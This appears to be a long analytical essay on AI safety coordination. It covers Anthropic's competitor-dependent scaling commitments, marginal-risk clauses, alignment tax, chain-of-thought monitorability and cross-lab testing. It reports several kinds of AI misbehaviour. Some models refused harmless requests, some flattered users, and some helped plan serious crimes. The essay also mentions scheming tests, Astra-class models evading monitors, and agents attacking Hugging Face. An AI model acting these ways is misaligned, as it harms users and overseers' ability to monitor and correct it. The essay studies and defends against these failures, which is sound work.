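Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the current one, in force since 8 July. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals, though it doesn't guarantee to meet them. Once its models can automate AI research, it will log and analyse all critical development work and pursue ambitious security research. But it says it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

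The promises that depend on rivals are in "Appendix A: Commitments Related to Competitors", which covers three situations.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
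| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

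The first two promises take effect only when a model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines in two ways. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If the effective computing power behind a model normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold. In July, Anthropic added that steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have slowed sharply without help from AI.

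Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a "significant lead". It comes closest to a definition when it requires that no competitor will "soon" have such a model, but it doesn't define "soon" either. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. Clear evidence of such a lead would be hard to get, since American companies are within months of one another and keep their newest models internal.

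Now suppose company B is two months behind Anthropic and has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, its competitors are not all careful, and B has no better safeguard for Anthropic to copy, so none of the three promises applies, even though a careful developer most needs to know what it will do in this situation. Anthropic has not promised to pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It says it would "strongly consider" doing so, and in April it clarified that it remained free to pause (Anthropic (2026)).

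The second promise is also easy to escape, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there are four relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or 41%. For the promise to apply, Anthropic would also have to know that all four could.

If the argument that others already pose similar risks plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic must also publish how its models compare with its competitors' and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. A safety team at another company could ask for the same rule, since it requires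 leadership to put its view of its rivals in writing.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of the policy. He wanted the policy to push the company into building safeguards, to test practices that governments might later require, and to spread agreement about the risks. He thinks the old policy partly worked by those measures. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons than it otherwise would have, because the policy gave many separate teams the same demanding goal.

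He thought the next goals were out of reach. They implied protecting models from attack by states, perhaps within two years, which Anthropic couldn't have done without pausing, possibly for years. The pledge also made honest assessment harder, because staff had a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold if concluding otherwise would stop the company's work.

Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would help at present. He expects it would make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for rivals to recruit and raise money. He argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and a company that has dropped out is no longer the leader. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in future, but that the circumstances that would justify one are too hard to specify in advance. He regards Appendix A mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and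 doesn't claim that it solves the coordination problem.

The accusation of bad faith is harder to answer. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some outsiders recall staff telling them that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky says he always expected fundamental changes, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Even if he is right, the episode has made it harder for Anthropic to influence rivals by committing itself first, because a rival has little reason to adjust to a promise that Anthropic can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep.

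### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to describe its added risk as small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

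They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. If the company instead admits to a high risk in a report and justifies the release, it will cause much less alarm. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without adopting Anthropic's new reports and goals.

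Some of their suggestions would require little sacrifice and don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic could promise minimum staffing for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it did in early 2026. Amodei's legislative proposals in November 2026 partly address this criticism.

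The new system has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared its performance with that of outsiders who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic itself chose the goal, set the deadline and judged whether it had succeeded. However, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, the company postponed the training run even though no published rule clearly required it to. That decision is a better guide to whether it will hold back again than the wording of the policy.

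### Marginal-risk clauses in other frameworks

Anthropic is not the only company to make its precautions depend on its competitors. A marginal-risk clause lets a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found at least an implicit version in six of the 13 safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. Apart from Anthropic's, they were:

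| Company | What could justify weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer's model has a dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Its own model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Its own model does not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| Microsoft | Its own model adds little to existing tools, including open-weight models |
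| Amazon | Its own model gives no material help beyond public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

OpenAI set the clearest conditions for lowering its safeguards. It would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

If anyone can already get dangerous help from company B's model, strict safeguards on company A's may only annoy its customers. That is a plausible reason for A to lower its safeguards, but Williams and colleagues point out that A must first establish that B's model is as capable as its own, that B's safeguards really are weaker, and that lowering A's would not add meaningfully to the total risk.

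A can easily get the first two wrong. B may exaggerate its model's abilities, so A can't rely on B's published scores. B may also keep some safeguards secret, or have made its model safer in training in ways that outsiders can't see. If A overestimates the model's abilities or underestimates its safety, lowering A's own safeguards will seem more acceptable. Williams and colleagues remark that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

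### When weaker safeguards raise the total risk

Whether A can satisfy the third condition depends on how the harm happens. Suppose A has 100 million users and safeguards that stop 95% of attempts at serious misuse. B has 20 million users, an equally capable model, and safeguards that stop 50%. There are 100 would-be attackers a year. Serious accidents, such as dangerous medical advice, harm one in a million of A's users and ten in a million of B's. Now suppose A lowers its safeguards to B's level. The table shows the number of successful attacks or serious accidents a year, assuming that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

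| How the harm arises | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Every attacker uses only the weakest model, B's | 50 | 50 |
| Every attacker tries B's model, then A's if that fails | 52.5 | 75 |
| Attackers use whichever model they already have | 12.5 | 50 |
| Accidents among ordinary users | 300 | 1,200 |

Only the first row supports a marginal-risk clause, because A's safeguards make no difference if attackers know which model is weakest and try nothing else. If attackers try both models, A's safeguards stop 95% of those who failed with B's model before the change, but only half after it. In the third row, attackers are assumed to be spread across the two companies in proportion to their users, so five sixths of them encounter A's safeguards first. Accidents increase fourfold because most of the people exposed to them are A's customers.

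A safety team should therefore not apply a single marginal-risk argument to a whole model. The argument may be sound for a few well-informed attackers who want one particular kind of help, but badly wrong for medical advice. It can also fail for attackers who combine models. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that two models with somewhat different abilities can do more harm together than either alone.

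Small concessions can also add up. If each of five companies in turn takes a step that raises the total risk by 10%, the total ends up 61% higher, even though no single step looked large. One company's weak release may also lead several others to lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it is reacting to would slow this down but not prevent it, because each new release by a careless rival could still lower the standard that OpenAI has to beat.

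### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

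The promise addresses a real danger: two careful developers can push each other into taking risks. If company A were ahead and OpenAI joined it, A would have one fewer rival and more people to work on safety. But OpenAI would have to judge whether A was safety-conscious, and it would have commercial reasons to conclude that A wasn't. Several projects might also meet the condition at once, and the charter has no rule for choosing between them.

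A careless company B doesn't qualify for OpenAI's help, however close to success it is. That makes sense, because the help could let B finish its unsafe system sooner. But it leaves OpenAI with no stated plan for a careless rival that is ahead, just as Anthropic has none for one close behind. A company could fill this gap by saying in advance that it would share safety methods with B without helping to make B's model more capable, warn the government, or move its own staff from training to defence.

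### Anthropic and the US defence department

A company can also hold back by refusing a particular use of its models. In February 2026, the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from working with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work.

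The department therefore still had a capable model, as we would expect from the first premise of the argument for staying at the frontier. But a rival can take over the work without allowing every use that the first company refused. Altman said OpenAI's agreement had similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics thought the wording was too weak, and within days OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance. Anthropic's refusal may have helped by making those two uses a public issue, though OpenAI might have insisted on limits anyway.

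This kind of refusal doesn't slow the race, since Anthropic kept training models. It is also a poor guide to what would happen if a company delayed a training run, because in this case a rival could offer a replacement the same day. To judge whether such a refusal worked, a safety team should compare what the customer wanted with what the replacement supplier actually permits. In this case, much of the information about what the supplier permits is classified.

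### Putting the choice to the leadership

A team that recommends holding back should first work out how much of the benefit depends on rivals. Having fewer accidents among the company's own users is a benefit whatever rivals do, and the team can estimate the reduction from its own records. A benefit that disappears if attackers switch to a rival's model is worth less, and one that requires rivals to delay too is worth even less. If preventing accidents is enough to justify the delay, the leadership doesn't need to settle the argument about racing with rivals.

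The team should also propose what would end the delay, such as a test result or a finished repair, because an open-ended pause is harder to get approved and more likely to be abandoned. If the delay is meant to influence others, they need to know the reason for it. Karnofsky's warning about looking alarmist applies most strongly to a company that stops without publishing evidence, so company A should release the test that revealed its fault when it announces the delay.

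The delay has failed if the safety staff spend it waiting for computing power that never arrives, or if A releases the model on the new date with the fault still there. It has failed as an example to B if B reads the evidence and doesn't run the test. In that case A still has a safer model, but it should not count on B's cooperation when deciding whether to delay again.

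## Getting other developers to adopt safety methods

Company A repaired only one model during its three-month delay. If its safety team publishes the test that exposed the fault and an easy way to repair it, company B may repair its own model too. Whether it does depends largely on the safety tax, which is what a developer gives up to make its AI safer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates this with a deliberately impractical proposal that everyone build only AI as weak as that of 2010. Such AI couldn't cause a catastrophe, but the tax would be so high that many developers would refuse to go along.

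The alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make an AI system safe. An introduction to the idea by markovial and Dakara describes two extremes. At one, developers give up nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unsafe system. At the other, making a system safe removes everything that made it useful. Real methods fall in between. *Alignment tax*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to accept the tax and reducing it. A safety team can do much to reduce the tax by itself.

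### What a rival will pay

Developers will adopt a safety method on their own only if they expect to gain more from it than it costs them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training run uses $1 billion of computing power and a method lowers the chance of a serious accident by five percentage points. An accident would cost the developer $600 million and everyone else $3 billion. The method costs either 10% of the computing power ($100 million) or 1% ($10 million).

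| Developer | What it counts | Value it sees | Adopts at 10%? | Adopts at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Everyone's losses | $180 million | Yes | Yes |
| Careless | Only its own losses | $30 million | No | Yes, if someone there notices the method |
| Sincerely optimistic | Everyone's losses, but it expects a reduction of only half a point | $18 million | No | Yes |
| Secret, with no customers to lose | Its own losses, which are only $100 million | $5 million | No | No |

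A developer that is both careless and optimistic values the method at $3 million, so it wouldn't adopt it at either price. A developer with harmful aims may gladly pay for a method that makes its model obey, but it wouldn't adopt one that makes the model refuse to help with an attack, even for free.

Reducing the cost from 10% to 1% therefore leads two more developers to adopt the method, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. The incentive to prevent the worst accidents is weaker than the table suggests, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. As the harm grows, more of it falls on other people, whose losses a careless developer ignores.

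### Preparing a method for other companies

Company A should start with methods that are likely to work on models it didn't build. For example, a behaviour test that only sends messages and reads the replies can run on almost any model, unlike a repair that depends on A's own training software. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the safety tax by how complicated a method is to install and how much general ability the model loses, and its own method does fairly well on both. The method adds synthetic data to the material a model already trains on, so it needs no new algorithm or model design, and the loss of general ability appears marginal.

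The safety team should try its method on another developer's open-weight model, then publish the code and the tests. A less careful developer can then check the result privately on its own model, without trusting the company's figures or admitting to a fault.

The publication should also give scores for general ability with and without the method, the extra computing power it used, and the number of days A's engineers needed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. Methods for reducing such losses helped but did not eliminate them. B's managers will know this, so if A leaves these figures out, they will probably assume that the method greatly reduces ability or takes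 a lot of computing power and work.

A few worried employees at a careless company can run a safety test or check agents' logs without much permission, but research managers have to approve anything that changes a training run. A safety team at another company should therefore send its test to those employees first, because a bad result on their own company's model will help them argue for a change to its training.

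### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei believes that a company can pull its rivals towards safer practice by showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He calls this a race to the top, and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt published methods. Recruits and sometimes customers prefer the more responsible company, so its rivals copy it. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee the whole industry.

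Each channel can convey misleading information. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) likes the recruitment effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care. He also doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy for its own use.

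Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and says people underestimate them because they are often implicit and decentralised. He may be right, but being implicit and decentralised also makes them hard to verify. If developer B starts doing what developer A does, B may have copied A, or both may have responded to the same law, customer or accident. The best evidence of copying is a statement from B that it is following A, or B's use of A's code.

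By this standard, Altman's promise to follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators is the clearest case. These are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic had committed to this on its own, and Altman called it a "great idea". OpenAI was also under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face, but Altman was plainly responding to Amodei.

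OpenAI then did less than Altman had promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They may see some of the internal material that OpenAI's researchers see, including source code and training data. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that they don't have employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

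The accord also committed Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to independent outside assessment. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the accord's commitments don't seem to go much further than those frontier companies had already made. Anthropic's example may have influenced the text, but these four companies signed at the White House, so the government's request explains their promise at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

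### How safety frameworks spread

The evaluation group METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

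Anthropic's example probably helped, since it showed that a company could publish a safety framework and stay in business. But the idea came from METR, and governments organised the promise that companies signed in Seoul. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) records that more than half of the frameworks appeared or were announced only in 2025, so most companies acted well after they or their competitors had signed. A newer framework also can't count as voluntary copying if California's law required it.

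All 12 documents describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to testing for a model's full abilities. Cohere's and Nvidia's documents emphasize risks in particular fields more than catastrophes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, but a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%. Those practices were public, and at least one competitor had already accepted each of them. Companies had copied the idea of having a framework much more readily than they had copied the strongest parts of one another's frameworks.

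Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies had a mixed record on the earlier voluntary promises that outsiders could check. The *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence that companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights against theft. This fits the idea of a safety tax, because watermarking takes few resources and strong security slows everyone's work.

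A published framework doesn't guarantee later improvement either. xAI had one by December 2025 but fell from fourth to seventh in the next AI Safety Index, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Because these are ranks, part of each change may be due to what other companies did.

### A shared test of model behaviour

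Petri, a program from Anthropic, follows most of the steps for making a method easy to copy. One AI model plays a user and invents situations to test a second model, and a third scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic released the code in October 2025, after using earlier versions on its own models and in a joint exercise with OpenAI. AISI also tried a pre-release version on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

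Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for models to notice they are being tested. In May 2026 the company handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Rivals may be more willing to use a test that a competitor no longer controls. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now offers more than 170 scenarios and describes the program as a collaboration with AISI's red team, the staff who try to make models misbehave.

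AISI has adopted Petri, since it uses and develops the same code, but it is a government institute. Neither Anthropic nor Meridian names a rival developer that routinely runs Petri before a release. Such an example would be evidence that Anthropic had changed a competitor's practice. Petri can still affect B without B's cooperation, because outsiders can run it on B's released models and publish the results.

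### Keeping models' reasoning readable

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asked developers to consider how their design decisions might affect people's ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, published a paper also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommended that developers publish tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", and prefer designs in which a model must write down long chains of reasoning. The last two recommendations apply only "all else equal".

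Companies that supported the norm have broken it by accident. If the program that assigns rewards in training has access to a model's reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a reward instead of reasoning that reveals its plans. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning in this way for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected Opus 4.6. OpenAI found that it had made a similar mistake when it built an automatic detector and scanned its past training runs (Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*). A safety team could help by publishing a similar detector, because companies that already accept the norm need only a way to follow it.

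OpenAI's Astra was a harder test because the norm conflicted with efficiency. An ordinary model passes its data through its layers once for each piece of text it writes. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which repeats some layers for each piece, so more of the reasoning can stay unwritten. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If that held for frontier models, a company that refused to use loops would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance, far more than the 10% tax that most developers in the example wouldn't accept. The real advantage may be much smaller. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* mentions one result in which running a block of layers twice made a model perform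 like one about 1.4 times its size.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, replied that the longest calculation Astra could do without writing anything down was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka, an AI researcher, added that repeating layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that enlarging a model also lets it do more without writing. Ryan Greenblatt worried that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of loops later. Others feared that competitors would copy the design and take it further.

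OpenAI says it limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible, so it apparently gave up some efficiency to follow the norm. It also had its own reason to do this, since it relies on reading the reasoning to catch misbehaving agents. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors when testers told them to, though Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

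The argument over Astra was hard to settle because nobody had agreed how much unwritten reasoning was too much. A possible measure already existed. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, published in March 2026 by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest calculation a model can make without readable intermediate steps. Pachocki's figure resembles this measure, but he doesn't mention it in his statement, so he may have arrived at it independently.

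Redwood Research adopted the measure and cited its source. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to let outsiders verify this depth for every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It also asks companies to publish how they trade performance against readability. Outsiders could then check whether a company was keeping to the norm.

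Norms like this also depend on particular people. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, had all co-written the 2025 paper. Whatever the reason, the firings left OpenAI with three fewer informed advocates for the norm.

### When a safety method speeds up the race

Safety methods spread most easily when they improve the product, but these methods can also speed up the race between developers. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to make AI do what people want.

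Reinforcement learning from human feedback also made language models much easier to use, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that increasingly capable systems could be deployed widely because they had become better at following instructions and respecting limits. The training reduced some abilities, such as translation and reading comprehension, but developers evidently thought the gain was worth it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests the term "alignment subsidy" for a safety method that brings its user a net benefit.

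Nobody knows how much earlier the race began because of this, since developers might soon have found another way to make their models useful. But a safety team can ask its own product managers whether they would want a new method even if it did nothing for safety. If they would, rivals will probably discover or copy it anyway, so publishing it does little for safety and may speed up the race. Tests and detectors are usually a better choice because they reveal faults without making the model more useful.

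### The argument from uneven adoption

Costly methods carry the opposite danger. Some people in the AI safety movement argue that research can make matters worse if governments don't require anyone to use the results. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use the AI in their own research.
2. Developers with higher safety standards progress more slowly.
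3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, cautious developers adopt more new safeguards than reckless ones do.

Each new safeguard then slows the cautious developers further, until a reckless developer leads. On this view, strong safety research with weak regulation produces a more reckless leader than any other combination, so the movement should put more money and people into policy.

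The size of this effect depends on the safety tax. Suppose companies A and B start level, and progress is proportional to the computing power left for improving their models. If only A adopts five methods, each taking 10% of what remains, A keeps 59% (0.9⁵) of its computing power for improving its models. After a year it is almost five months behind B, which is more than many estimates of the gap between leading American companies. If each method takes 1%, A is about 18 days behind after a year.

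The argument also leaves out research that reduces how much existing safeguards slow development. If A already uses those five methods and its team cuts the slowdown from each from 10% to 2%, A falls only about five weeks behind in a year instead of five months. This research helps cautious developers most, because they already use the safeguards.

Some evidence counts against the second premise. Anthropic has the best grade in the AI Safety Index and is also at the frontier, perhaps because its practices attract staff and customers. Defenders of the argument can reply that this combination may not last, especially once AI does most AI research and a small lead grows quickly. For the fourth premise, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites companies that have closed safety teams as evidence that developers are minimising the tax. This is weak evidence, since a company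 can move the work elsewhere, but the uneven quality of safety frameworks also supports the premise.

More regulation, the proposed remedy, also needs research, because a government can't sensibly require a test that nobody has built. The argument is still a good reason for A not to adopt a method with a high tax alone and hope that B will follow. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases the choice between voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements on the size of the tax. A team whose method has a 10% tax should first try to reduce it. If it can't, it should offer its evidence to people who could require B to adopt the method too.

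### Developers this route does not reach

Publishing a safety method can't change a developer that wants the harm the method prevents. It also does little about people who run stolen or open-weight models, because they can train away a model's refusals and the model's original developer can't monitor how they use it.

A secret project can read everything company A publishes, and may use it. A's team will probably never find out whether it did, so the team shouldn't count such a project among its successes.

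Other developers are open about their work but have shown little interest in safety methods so far. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese company was among the 12 companies that had frameworks in December 2025. They might still adopt a free test or a repair that pleases their customers. If they expected to lose more than they gained by adopting a method, somebody would have to pay them, make an agreement with them or compel them.

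## Sharing warnings and testing one another's models

Company A can warn company B about the fault before finishing its own repair. An early warning might reach B before B releases its model. A's safety team may have other discoveries to share. The table shows what a rival would need in each case and what the team should withhold.

| What A has found | What B needs | Channel | What A should hold back |
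|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability, such as a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) | Working examples, and which models they defeat | B's security staff, directly or through an industry body | The examples, from the public, until other companies have had time to respond |
| A dangerous capability, such as useful help with a pathogen | Which ability it is and how to test for it | An industry body or government testers | The model's harmful answers and the training that produced the ability |
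| Misbehaviour, such as acting differently during tests | The test, the failure rate and some transcripts | Private notice to B, then publication | Details of A's training that B doesn't need to run the test |
| An attack under way | The accounts, addresses and methods the attackers are using | A call to B's security staff, any victim and the police | Customers' private data, and anything that would help the attackers avoid detection |

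A team can usually report a dangerous capability without revealing the dangerous details. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) disclosed that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had explained how to weaponise anthrax and showed which safeguard had failed, but it left the steps out of the transcript.

Trade secrets are harder to keep out of the warning. Company A traced its fault to one stage of training, and B could repair its own model faster if it knew which stage. But a full description of that stage might also show B how to make its models more capable. A can first send B the test, then decide how much to say about the cause once B has found the same fault.

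The team won't have time to get the usual approvals during an attack, so it needs standing permission specifying whom it may call and what it may tell them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that also published advice on keeping models' reasoning readable. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes:

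- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model trains on);
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts;
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Company A's fault doesn't clearly belong to any of the three, though members could treat it as a weakness that compromises a model's safety.

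The receiving company may use what it learns only for safety and security, for example to improve its tests and monitoring or to create training data that closes a known gap. It may not use a warning about a dangerous ability to help build a stronger product. The forum's description doesn't explain how a sender would find out if a rival did so.

The forum admits that companies share less when they fear legal liability, a regulator's penalty or the loss of a competitive advantage. It wants governments to ensure that passing a warning to a rival doesn't by itself trigger a duty to file an official report. It also thinks companies should report near-misses through voluntary channels. That would encourage members to be candid with each other, but a regulator would hear about fewer of the events that come before an accident.

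The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says members have used the arrangement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things. The forum has also used shared information to write guidance and build test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful research in biology and computer security. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but doesn't describe a case in which one company's warning changed another's model. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, wrote that very few details of how the sharing works were public.

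The companies that most need warnings are outside the forum. The four companies with the highest grades in the 2026 AI Safety Index are all members, and the five with the lowest (Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are not. In February the forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, isn't a member either, so a channel limited to developers would not have reached it.

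### The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies can also test one another's models for faults. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the ordinary developer interface, and each relaxed some of the filters outside its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

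Anthropic mainly used an early version of Petri, with Claude models playing the user and judging the results. It ran about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model, and 250 longer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with serious crimes, including planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged compliance. A direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most tests. It also refused harmless requests more often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 tended somewhat to flatter users, and in some conversations models ended up encouraging people who seemed to be delusional.

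In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions that tested whether models invent facts, they declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often but also made up more facts. In tests for scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering.

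Neither company claimed that the comparison was fair. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made errors in using its tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI reused attacks that its testers had found against its own models, so they may have missed some of Claude's weaknesses. Both companies also tested models in artificial situations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is hard to ensure that such results mean much outside the test.

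The exercise's influence on either company is hard to establish. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic reported that its next model, Opus 4.1, was significantly better at resisting misuse, but didn't attribute this to OpenAI's tests. The clearest benefit was that each company saw tests it hadn't thought of. Anthropic's praise for o3 is also more believable than the same praise from OpenAI would have been, because Anthropic had nothing to gain from it.

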